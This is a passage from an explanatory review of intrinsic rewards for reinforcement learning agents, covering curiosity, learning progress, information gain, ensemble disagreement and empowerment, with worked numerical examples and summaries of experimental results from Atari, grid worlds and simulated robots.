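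An agent rewarded for surprise can collect points even if it never sees the score. Burda and colleagues suggest this happens because game designers lead players through a series of new sights and put the rewards along the way. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out scores points and leaves a more complicated wall, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore gets the most surprise by staying alive and breaking bricks.

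This explanation came after the results, and the study did not test it on comparable games whose designers had placed rewards elsewhere. But in some of the games it did include, seeking surprise does not earn points, and there the agent still sought surprise. In Pong, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of winning. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the emulator malfunctioned. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play.

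*GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which presents a testbed of video games for self-improving agents, cites the 2018 study as evidence that curiosity can make external reward unnecessary in simple environments such as Atari. The claim is fair for a few games like Breakout, but beating random play is a weak test, and the agent with the best features failed it in a quarter of the games. *GameBoyWorlds* uses a related reward, given for screens unlike those already seen, and reports that agents often learned a single route to one rewarding event, such as entering a new map.

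The result probably also depends on death being predictable. In most of these games, dying returns the player to a familiar starting point, so a curious agent learns to avoid it even without a penalty for dying. A curious robot that has never seen a vase break would not have this reason to avoid breaking one, since the broken vase would be the more surprising outcome.

### The noisy television

Rewarding prediction error has a second weakness, the noisy-TV problem, which does not depend on where the rewards are. Even a perfect model cannot predict truly random events, such as the static on a television, so an agent rewarded for surprise has no reason to stop watching them.

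Burda and colleagues did not see this in their games, so they set up a test for it in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random one. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

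The inverse-dynamics features had worked despite white noise in the Doom maze, where the noise was unrelated to the agent's actions. Here the agent causes the noise. A sudden change of channel is strong evidence that the agent pressed the channel button, so training an encoder to recover actions encourages it to represent the change. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity on a simple task where a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The agent visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed, but only 13% when they added an action that froze the car and returned random observations.

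Burda and colleagues point out that, even without true randomness, prediction errors may never shrink if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple or part of the world is hidden.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) argue in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that better learning would not remove the attraction either. They describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays dark. Play does not reveal this, but the display keeps running, showing digits that the agent sets and colours determined by a fair coin. The agent knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it.

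The first observation gives 2 bits of surprise on average in either mode. After that, the live display adds 1 bit at every second step, and the dark one adds nothing. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises surprise skips the inspection, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The fault is in the reward, because the agent is maximising it correctly.

### Paying for improvement

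Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward, from 1990, was plain prediction error. *Driven by Compression Progress* explains that this optimistically assumed the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. In 1991 he proposed rewarding the improvement itself, now called learning progress. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write it as

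r_intrinsic = log p(s′ | s, a, new model) − log p(s′ | s, a, old model)

Here s′ is the observation that followed action a in situation s. The old and new models are the world model before and after it trained on that observation. The reward is the number of bits by which this training made the observation less surprising.

Suppose a door always opens when the agent pushes it. If one push raises the model's probability for this from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the next push raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, the reward is 0.17 bits, and the reward approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. If a screen shows heads or tails at random, a model that already gives each a probability of 0.5 can't improve. Each result still carries 1 bit of surprise, but the reward is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. A dark room also gives no reward, because the model predicts it perfectly both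 before and after the update. *Driven by Compression Progress* therefore treats white noise and darkness as equally boring.

In practice, the agent still gets a little reward from noise. A neural network that trains on "heads" usually becomes slightly more confident of heads, say 0.55 instead of 0.5, and testing it on the same toss then shows a gain of 0.14 bits. If tails comes next, the network moves back and appears to gain again. Unless the network's updates shrink, the agent can collect these rewards indefinitely without getting any better at predicting the coin. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) makes the related criticism that the error after one update is a noisy estimate of the error that will remain in the end, and a poor one until the world model has nearly finished learning. Its method trains another network to predict the final error for each situation, and rewards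 the agent with the current error minus that prediction. In a small grid world with both learnable and random squares, this reward produced a more accurate world model, and did so faster, than rewards based on prediction error, visit counts or RND.

The other obstacle has been the amount of computation required. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, since the program must keep updating and retesting its model. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid these repeated updates by using sequence models that adapt to a new world from the record of past steps in their input, without retraining. They proved that such a model's predictions cannot in general yield the reward defined above, because calculating that reward requires the model to predict an observation again after seeing it.

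### Learning progress on noisy Atari

Hou and colleagues avoid testing a model on data it has just trained on. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward compares the two on a fresh observation:

r_intrinsic = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

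If the previous model's expected error was 0.04 and the current one's is 0.02, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. For static, the two errors are about equal and the reward is close to zero on average. Using a predicted error also reduces the effect of chance. When the comparison is with a single older model, the reward can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

The Atari tests added two idle actions to each game. In the noisy version, choosing an idle action replaced the screen with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring got the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left its Ms. Pac-Man score almost unchanged. The method that scored highest on the clean version of Space Invaders fell to zero on the noisy one. These tests mainly measure resistance to noise rather than exploration, since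 agents can score points every few seconds in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

The researchers also ran Montezuma's Revenge, without added noise, which is a better test of exploration. The new method achieved a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. The new method's intrinsic reward faded as the agent became familiar with an area, then jumped when it entered a new one. The researchers also report that Never Give Up scored nothing in 50 million steps, but this is weak evidence against it, because they had to rebuild that agent and the original trained for far longer.

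The advantage is smaller without noise. In the clean version of the hill-climbing task, the method covered 77% of the combinations, behind four rivals. The best of these, an ensemble that rewards disagreement among several world models, reached 91%. With noise, the new method came first at 67%, against 61% for the ensemble, but results varied by more than that gap across five runs. In a three-room maze, it was about level with the best rival until noise was added. The proof that the reward tracks information gained also assumes that noise follows a bell curve and is the same size everywhere, and random photographs that appear only after certain actions don't fit that assumption.

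### Skills that come and go

Every reward in this section shrinks as the agent learns, so the agent's objective keeps changing slightly. Pathak and colleagues saw the effects of this in Mario. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third without further training. After 1.5 million more training iterations on the third level, with curiosity as the only reward, it covered 98. The agent had reached a point it could not pass, and everything before that point had become predictable. It therefore received almost no reward and its policy got worse, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

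In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm with two cubes for 100,000 episodes, using prediction error as the only reward. The arm first pushed the cubes about, then learned to push them up the sloping walls of the bin, which made them easier to grasp. After about 15,000 episodes it began to favour the red cube and went through a first period of lifting it, and by 25,000 it could pick up a cube without using the walls. From about 40,000 it carried cubes out of the workspace, at 70,000 it balanced them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it tried moving both at once. A simulated humanoid learned to balance, stumble, stand on one leg, sit down and leap backwards.

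No one had specified any of these skills, and several would be useful. But a single network held the whole policy, so learning each new behaviour overwrote parts of earlier ones. The loss wasn't always permanent, since the humanoid returned to balancing, with variations, after about 70,000 episodes. Still, an engineer who saved only the final policy would have lost most of what the agent had learned to do.

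Groth and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the arm's policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five copies chosen at random from one period of the curious training. Copies from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 sped up learning considerably, about as much as hand-designed extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube. The experiment covers only one task, and some of the copies could probably already lift the cube, since the curious arm was doing so during that period. Groth and colleagues also chose the period using knowledge that an agent would not have. They leave open how a program could work out for itself which of its short-lived skills are worth keeping.

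## What would it mean to reward information itself?

A reward for surprise pays for noise, and a reward for learning progress depends on how one particular model happens to train. Statistics offers a measure with neither fault, at least on paper. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed rating an experiment by how much its result should reduce uncertainty about whatever the experimenter wants to know. For an agent, the measure is information gain:

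I(s; θ | h) = H(θ | h) − expected H(θ | h, s)

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the world, h for the history of the agent's actions and observations, and s for its next observation. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which equals log₂ n bits when there are n equally likely possibilities. The left side is the mutual information between the next observation and the unknown facts, given the history.

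### Four boxes

Suppose a ring is in one of four boxes, and the agent thinks each box is equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

If a ring is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, an agent looking for it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the agent opens the first box, it finds the ring a quarter of the time. Otherwise three boxes remain, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the information gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If the agent instead asks an honest witness whether the ring is in one of the first two boxes, either answer leaves two boxes, and the gain is exactly 1 bit. Watching somebody toss a fair coin brings 1 bit of surprise, but the gain is 0 because the agent learns nothing about the ring.

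The agent can calculate all these numbers before it acts, because they are averages over results it has not yet seen. This answers Ady and colleagues' complaint that an agent gets a novelty reward for something only once it is no longer new.

A single result can still leave the agent less certain. If it was 90% sure of the first box and finds it empty, its uncertainty rises from 0.63 bits to 1.58. Programs that pay after the event therefore often measure how far the agent's beliefs moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

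KL = sum of new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

Finding the box empty raises the probability of each of the other three from 1/30 to 1/3, which moves the learner's beliefs by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) shows that the average movement equals the information gain for a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

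### Surprise is information plus noise

Elmoznino and colleagues prove an identity that explains both the appeal of surprise and its weakness:

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

The noise term is H(s | h, θ), the uncertainty about the next observation that would remain even if the agent knew every fact about the world. The identity assumes that the agent's predictions correctly average over the worlds it considers possible.

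| Action | Expected surprise | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open one box | 0.81 bits | 0.81 | 0 |
| Ask an honest witness about the first two boxes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ask a witness who answers wrongly 11% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Watch a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a world without randomness, surprise and information gain are the same reward. Elmoznino and colleagues tested this in Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret colour code and is told how many pegs are right. Policies trained on surprise played almost optimally. In a noisy version, each game had a trap colour, which the program replaced with a random colour wherever it appeared in a guess before giving feedback. Policies trained on surprise then did worse than random guessing. In another test, the agent chose where to sample an unknown function, with heavy measurement noise in some regions.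 As training went on, the policy earned more surprise but learned less about the function.

Noise can be informative for a while if the agent doesn't know its pattern. If the agent starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, the first toss gives 0.28 bits of information about the bias, and the hundredth gives about 0.007 bits.

### A reward that runs out

Expected gains from successive observations add up. Over a whole run, the total is the initial uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left at the end, so it can never exceed H(θ). In the box example the limit is 2 bits. Two well-chosen questions earn 1 bit each. An agent that opens the boxes one by one until it knows where the ring is expects 0.81 bits from the first box, 0.69 from the second and 0.5 from the third, which is also 2. (The later figures allow for the chance that the search has already ended.)

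*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses this limit to prove that an agent's exploration dies away. The agent explores by handing control to a human mentor, with a probability of at most a constant times the information it expects to gain. Since the total gain is finite, the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is finite too, so those probabilities must approach zero. Information gain therefore cannot keep an agent curious forever about an unchanging world unless its initial uncertainty is infinite.

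The measure also treats every bit alike. A bit about the ring earns no more than a bit about the colour of the box's lining, even if only the ring is worth anything. (The value of information for a task is a separate quantity.)

### Does it run out too soon?

If the agent also has a task, it matters how fast the reward fades. Between 100 and 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the typical error in the estimate of its bias falls tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, while the information gain per toss falls a hundredfold, from about 0.007 bits to 0.00007.

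Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that this mismatch can harm an agent's performance. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a single objective scores each action by its expected reward plus the information it should yield. In small worlds with a fixed goal, an agent that adds information gain to reward with a fixed weight can abandon the best action after some bad luck and never try it again. Its losses then grow in proportion to playing time. Kolter and Ng had found the same fault in count bonuses that shrink as 1/N.

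Using the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, fixes this because the bonus then shrinks at the same rate as the error. But an agent with this bonus has no better guarantee than one that counts visits. The square-root bonus has an advantage when someone picks the goals after seeing the agent's data, or when the agent sets its own goals from that data. It stays adequate for every goal at once, whereas a bonus designed around one goal can fail badly. This robustness is not unique to information, since an older type of confidence bound that ignores the reward is equally robust.

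The choice of θ matters too. Kandemir and Çelikok give a case where the agent must also learn which raw observations each situation produces. It prefers a worse action because that action yields many different observations, and when there are enough of them, it prefers that action throughout.

### VIME

With four boxes, an agent can keep a probability for every possible world, but when the world model is a neural network, θ is a list of thousands of weights and exact updating is infeasible. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the exact belief with a simple approximation in which each weight has a mean and a spread instead of a single value. After each step, the program computes how much training on the new observation would shift these means and spreads, and adds the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one to the external reward.

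The same shift in belief produces a larger divergence when the agent was more confident beforehand. If a weight's mean moves by 0.1 while its standard deviation stays at 0.5, the divergence is 0.03 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the same movement gives 2.9 bits.

The program also divides each reward by a typical recent value. This keeps the scale steady but removes the limit on the total. If all gains fall tenfold, the rescaled reward soon returns to its old level. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the differences between rewards disappear once the model has learned everything.

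The VIME experiments used simulated machines whose sensors report positions and speeds instead of images. Counting is impractical even there, because splitting each of a two-legged walker's 26 measurements and controls into ten ranges would require a table with 10²⁶ entries. In three tasks the agent got a reward only for success: driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright, or making a simulated cheetah run more than five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never succeeded, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did poorly. VIME reached the goal in most cases. It also made progress on a task in which a two-link swimmer must learn to swim before it can collect any reward, where earlier methods had made none. Extra exploration was unnecessary on a simple pole-balancing task, where following the reward already leads to the best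 policy.

*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) kept VIME's reward and policy learner but represented the uncertainty about the model's weights more accurately, which made exploration more efficient on all three tasks tested.

According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), count and pseudo-count bonuses also measure information gain. The agent's model in this case describes which observations occur, whereas VIME's model describes the effects of actions.

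### Disagreement among world models

An approximation that needs less computation is to train several world models and send the agent where their predictions disagree. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) used five models, each starting from different random weights and trained on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions.

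The models' predictions converge in familiar places and, with enough data, on noise too. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. Models that minimise squared error all learn to predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero, while each model's error stays at 0.25. Rewarding disagreement outperformed rewarding prediction error in Burda and colleagues' maze with the television, and the two did about equally well without it.

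Pathak and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects on about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. However, the disagreement and prediction-error policies differed in how they were trained as well as in their rewards. The disagreement policy learned directly from the gradient of its reward, which is possible because disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, while the prediction-error policy learned by trial and error.

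That property also lets an agent compute the reward for actions it has only imagined. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used this in an agent called Plan2Explore. It learns a world model from images, imagines sequences of actions inside it, and trains its policy to reach places where five small predictors are expected to disagree.

The identity above can be rearranged to give information gain as total uncertainty minus noise. If every predictor assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, the noise term is constant, so maximising information gain means maximising the spread of the combined prediction. Plan2Explore uses the variance of the predictors as a stand-in for that spread. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) instead proves that the sum of a model's reducible uncertainties gives an upper bound on its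 average information gain.

Plan2Explore explored with simulated bodies, such as a walker and a cheetah, without any task. Sekar and colleagues then gave it a reward function for a task, and it trained a policy for that task entirely in imagination. The table shows average scores over 20 tasks. The agent in each row learned from the same amount of experience but collected it differently.

| What guided the collection of experience | Average score |
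|---|---|
| The task's own reward (an agent called Dreamer) | 695 |
| Disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 564 |
| Prediction error | 489 |
| Random actions | 342 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score, so Sekar and colleagues are generous in writing that it almost matches Dreamer. It beat prediction error on 12 of the 20 tasks, and one of them, swinging up a pendulum, accounts for half of its average lead. On four tasks, random actions collected more useful data than Plan2Explore did. Its lead over prediction error is modest, which is about what the identity would suggest, since these simulations contain almost no randomness.

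Planning ahead and exploring broadly made a clearer difference. With a little practice on each of eight tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 644, while a version that could look only one step beyond its past experience averaged 259. Dreamer, trained only to make the cheetah run forward, could not make it run backward or flip over, but Plan2Explore's model supported all of these tasks. Undirected exploration is therefore most useful to a designer who doesn't yet know what the task will be.

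These methods have hardly been tested on the hard-exploration games. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), lists Montezuma's Revenge scores for many novelty bonuses but none for VIME or for any method based on disagreement.

### Can predictions alone measure information?

Both approximations need access to a model's internals or several copies of the model. Elmoznino and colleagues used sequence models that provide only predictions, and asked whether these are enough to measure information gain.

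No reward that a program can calculate from finitely many of the model's predicted probabilities has an average that equals the information gain in every set of possible worlds. This holds even if the model also makes predictions with parts of the record masked. The proof constructs two sets of worlds that give the same average reward but different information gains. It applies where the next observation depends partly on the current one and partly on chance, which covers most settings outside board games and puzzles.

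Their best candidate compares how well the model predicts the rest of a run with an observation in the record and with that observation masked. On average this gives

reward = information gain + carry-over − shortfall

Carry-over is how much an observation helps predict the next one even when the agent already knows how the world works. Suppose a robot knows a house perfectly but its wheels sometimes slip. Seeing which room it is in helps it predict the next view, so the robot earns a reward even though it has learned nothing about the house. The shortfall is information about the world that the rest of the run does not also reveal. As runs get longer, the shortfall vanishes but the carry-over remains.

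Experimental design has no carry-over, because each result depends only on the chosen experiment and the unknown facts, as in Mastermind. The reward therefore converges to the information gain as the run gets longer. These models cannot supply learning progress in general, but here the program can compute it by having the model predict the same result again, as if the agent had repeated the experiment. Learning progress overstates the information gain on average, while the masking reward understates it.

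In the function-sampling test, both rewards did as well as training directly on the measure of success. Both also still worked in the noisy versions of Mastermind and of Alchemy, a game about discovering what potions do to stones. All three tests were experimental-design problems, so it is unknown how much the carry-over would hurt in a sequential world. The predictor was also trained on data from random actions, so it may be less accurate on the more unusual data that a curious policy collects.

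### The best policies in the alarm world

Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent that could calculate information gain exactly and maximise it perfectly would explore as well as possible. They ask the same question about other intrinsic rewards.

By their test, policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a fixed procedure, which may use random numbers, can turn sufficiently long records from A into records just like those B would have produced, whichever world is the real one. In the alarm world, where the agent must choose once between inspecting the alarm and playing with the display, an agent that inspects can fabricate a realistic display record, but an agent that plays cannot fabricate the inspection result. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, so in the worst case the agent can only guess. Every policy that may skip inspection therefore explores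 strictly worse than one that always inspects.

| Reward | How the agent adds it up | What the best policies do |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (pseudo-count bonus) | Over any fixed run of 64 steps or more | Skip inspection |
| Surprise | With any discount factor between 0 and 1 | Skip inspection |
| Empowerment | With any such discount factor, or as a long-run average | Skip inspection |
| Information gain | With any such discount factor, or over any fixed run | Inspect |
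| Information gain | Over an unlimited run without discounting | Anything: all policies tie |

The novelty bonus fails even though it shrinks as a symbol is repeated. A bonus of 1/√N for the Nth sighting of a symbol totals 18.6 over 100 sightings of one symbol, but 25.5 over 50 sightings each of two symbols. A display that keeps showing different symbols therefore gives the agent more reward than a dark one, whether or not the symbols mean anything. Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions influence what it later observes, and the agent can change the display only in play mode.

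The tie for information gain arises because the agent can't expect to gain more information in total than its initial uncertainty. The agent gives probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that first rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on, so its initial uncertainty is 2 bits. Inspecting the alarm gives it 1 bit immediately and leaves an average of 1 bit to learn by waiting, while waiting without inspecting eventually gives it the same total. Inspecting therefore has an advantage only if the agent discounts the future.

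The tie is less damaging than it sounds. After a long silence, an agent that skipped inspection is almost certain that the alarm will never ring, and it is almost always right. It fails only if we require it to be accurate in every possible world, including those where the alarm is set for an extremely late time.

Even this weakness disappears when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some initial probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy that explores strictly better always has higher total information gain without discounting. If some policy can stand in for all others, the policies that can do so are exactly those that maximise information. Sometimes no such policy exists, for example when the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and permanently hides the other.

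Not every measure of changing beliefs has this property. Suppose one opening action reveals four random bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Under information gain, the first action earns 4 bits and the second at most 3. But if the reward is the total absolute change in probabilities, revealing all four bits at once earns 1.875, while revealing three one at a time earns 1 each, or 3 without discounting. The agent then prefers to learn less over more steps, even with a discount factor of 0.9.

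Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that ranks exploration correctly for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. In a small planning study, a related score that can be computed led to better policies than a standard belief-based reward in 18 of 22 sets of worlds and tied in two. An earlier benchmark of theirs had produced no wins.

These results concern the policies that each reward favours when the agent has a complete list of possible worlds and optimises perfectly. They don't show what a learning algorithm would find. A real agent might never discover the policy that maximises information. An agent trained on a reward for surprise might inspect a few times during training and learn the answer anyway.

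## What does an agent do if it values control over its surroundings?

Empowerment measures how far an agent's own actions can determine what it will observe, whereas novelty, surprise and information gain reward the agent for what it does observe. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment as a general-purpose goal for an animal or machine that does not know what it will need later, and advised such an agent to keep its options open. The paper's examples include money, social status and the number of moves open to a player in the board game Othello, all of which let their owner do many different things.

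The formal definition is

E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(a₁…aₙ; sₙ | s)

Here s is the current situation, a₁…aₙ is a sequence of n actions, and sₙ is the observation after the last of them. I is the mutual information between the actions and that observation, which is the number of bits someone who saw only the observation would learn about which actions the agent had chosen. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do from s, regardless of what it actually does.

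### Counting the cells within reach

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and every move works. Its n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in n steps. On an open floor, that number is 2n² + 2n + 1.

| Position | Cells in reach, 1 step | Empowerment | Cells in reach, 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
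| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Locked cell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The corner shows why the definition needs a maximum. Two of the five actions there run into a wall, so they have the same result as staying put. If the agent chose all five equally often, it would stay where it is 60% of the time, and its final position would carry only 1.37 bits. Choosing actions so that each of the three outcomes happens a third of the time gives 1.58 bits.

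Being able to reach many cells doesn't give an agent empowerment unless it can choose which one it reaches. An agent on ice that sends it to a random neighbouring cell, whatever it does, has zero empowerment. If the commands "left" and "right" are randomly swapped 11% of the time, the choice between them gives the agent 0.5 bits of empowerment instead of 1.

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid and calculated empowerment over five steps. On the open floor, it was 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocked some routes and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position became part of the outcome. But when the agent's sensor did not register the box, being able to push it added nothing.

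Empowerment therefore includes all the control that the agent can perceive, even if it is useless, and excludes any control that it can't perceive. The companion paper, *Empowerment*, describes a hypothetical creature in a dark place that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. If evolution selected for empowerment, it would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash helped the creature.

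### Guessing the action from the outcome

Exact calculation soon becomes infeasible. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) state that the computation required by the standard algorithm grows like Nᴷ × S², where N is the number of actions, K the number of steps and S the number of situations. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 9.8 million of ten. If each situation is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, S can be as large as 2⁴⁰⁰.

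Their alternative trains a neural network, called a decoder, to look at the situations before and after a sequence of actions and guess the sequence. This gives a lower bound:

empowerment ≥ H(a) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

H(a) is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the outcome, and q is the probability that the decoder gave to the actions the agent took. In the corner, an agent that chooses evenly among its three useful actions has an H(a) of 1.58 bits. A perfect decoder gives the right action a probability of 1, so the second term is zero and the estimate is exact. An untrained decoder that gives each action a probability of 1/3 makes the second term −1.58, so the estimate falls to zero even though the agent has as much control as before.

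In grid worlds small enough for exact calculation, the estimates peaked in the same places as the true values, such as the middle of a room or near the doors between two rooms. Without any external reward, the method produced behaviour that looks purposeful. In one world, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and near the locked door afterwards. In another, the agent blocked the entrance to a corridor with a wall as lava flooded the maze. All these calculations covered only the next five steps, so an opportunity further away could not affect them.

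### Learning skills that can be told apart

A similar guessing game can teach an agent what to do. In one experiment by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, the agent picks one of 30 numbered skills at random and follows it until it stops. A network then guesses the number from where the agent ended up, and the reward is

r_intrinsic = log₂ q(skill | start, end) − log₂ p(skill)

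A confident correct guess earns log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, while a guess no better than chance earns nothing. The skills learn to end in different parts of the grid, since otherwise the network would confuse them.

Each skill is a policy, so it can react to what happens along the way. In a four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, where random pushes kept moving the agent, fixed sequences of 25 actions could reliably reach only about 5 different places, while policies that reacted to each push could reach about 46. Estimates based on fixed sequences can therefore greatly understate how much control an agent has in a noisy environment.

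*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the skill-learning reward that did poorly in Kayal and colleagues' key-and-door worlds. Gregor and colleagues' network uses only the first and last situations to identify the skill, while DIAYN uses every situation along the way (*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, 2018). DIAYN also rewards varied actions. Simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump without any external reward, and one of the learned skills happened to solve the task in several standard tests.

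Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that learning skills is still different from seeking empowerment. A skill learner usually finds out what it can do from a fixed starting point, whereas an empowerment seeker goes to places from which it could do more. Their method trains one policy to learn skills and another to seek empowerment. The distinctness of the skills gives an estimate of the empowerment at the place where they start, and the second policy gets that estimate as its reward. In a test where only control of a ball counted, the second policy walked a simulated four-legged "ant" to the ball and waited beside it, and the skills then kicked the ball in different directions.

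### Control without learning

On an open floor that the agent knows perfectly, one-step empowerment stays at 2.32 bits even after a million visits, when information gain is zero and a count bonus has almost vanished. An agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to leave the best place it knows, and in Viteri and colleagues' alarm world it gives up information to keep control of a display. Static on a television does not attract it, which is an advantage over rewarding surprise. But a television with buttons for 100 channels offers 6.6 bits at every step, and that reward does not shrink with repetition.

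Unfamiliar places also get low scores, because the program cannot yet predict what actions do there. A lever that the agent has never pulled can get the same low estimate of control as a lever that does nothing reliable. Gregor and colleagues found that when a skill reached a new place, the network usually guessed the wrong skill, and the low reward discouraged the agent from returning. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of later methods, describes this as actively discouraging exploration. Gregor and colleagues designed a second algorithm to address the problem, and argued that an agent should aim for places where it expects to have the most control after learning. That is a much better goal for a learner, but the agent needs some way to judge in advance what it could learn to control.

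Rewarding an increase in empowerment is also closer to curiosity than rewarding its level. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that these gains are closely related to learning about causes. To gain control, a learner has to vary its actions and find out what each one changes.

Empowerment can also indicate where exploration is likely to be useful. Picking up a key, for example, lets the agent enter rooms it otherwise could not. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour, then use it as a bonus when an agent learns to reach new goals. They credit every step with the highest empowerment reached at any point in that run, so that the agent can leave a high-empowerment state without losing the bonus. They also reduce the bonus to zero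 by the middle of training.

The empowerment bonus sped up learning and improved performance in five combinations of task and recorded data, including moving a cube with a robot arm and crossing a maze, and made little difference in the rest. Adding it to RND also helped on several tasks, so it seems to provide something that a novelty bonus does not. But the method depends on recordings that somebody or something else has already collected, so part of the exploration is done before the bonus is used.

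### Lava, ice and the comfort zone

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared novelty, information gain and empowerment as rewards in a grid with walls, lava that kills the agent, and ice that makes it slip at random. It also tested the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. A tabular agent, which keeps a separate record for every position and direction, explored for 10,000 steps with each reward.

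The agent discovered the most when rewarded for information gain alone, but it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and often slid into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment alone, it stayed at its starting position and so never died. When rewarded for the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had recognised it. It made more discoveries per death than with information gain alone, but not more overall. A simple penalty for dying, which none of these rewards included, might have achieved a similar balance without measuring control.

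The second agent, Dreamer, learned its own description of the world from images. When rewarded for empowerment, it still stayed in the first room, although it explored all of that room. Combining rewards also helped it less. Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer on intrinsic rewards in four simpler kinds of world and tested it in new layouts with only external reward. Training on novelty or information gain worked best in predictable worlds, and training on empowerment worked best in random ones. Combinations generally did at least as well as single rewards.

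Information gain handled randomness poorly partly because of how the program measured it. For Dreamer, the reward was the difference between the situation its model predicted and the one it inferred after seeing the next image. Like surprise, this measure keeps rewarding random events even when the agent has nothing left to learn about them. The experiment therefore shows that empowerment can correct a noisy estimate of information gain, but a better estimate might need less correction.

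### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

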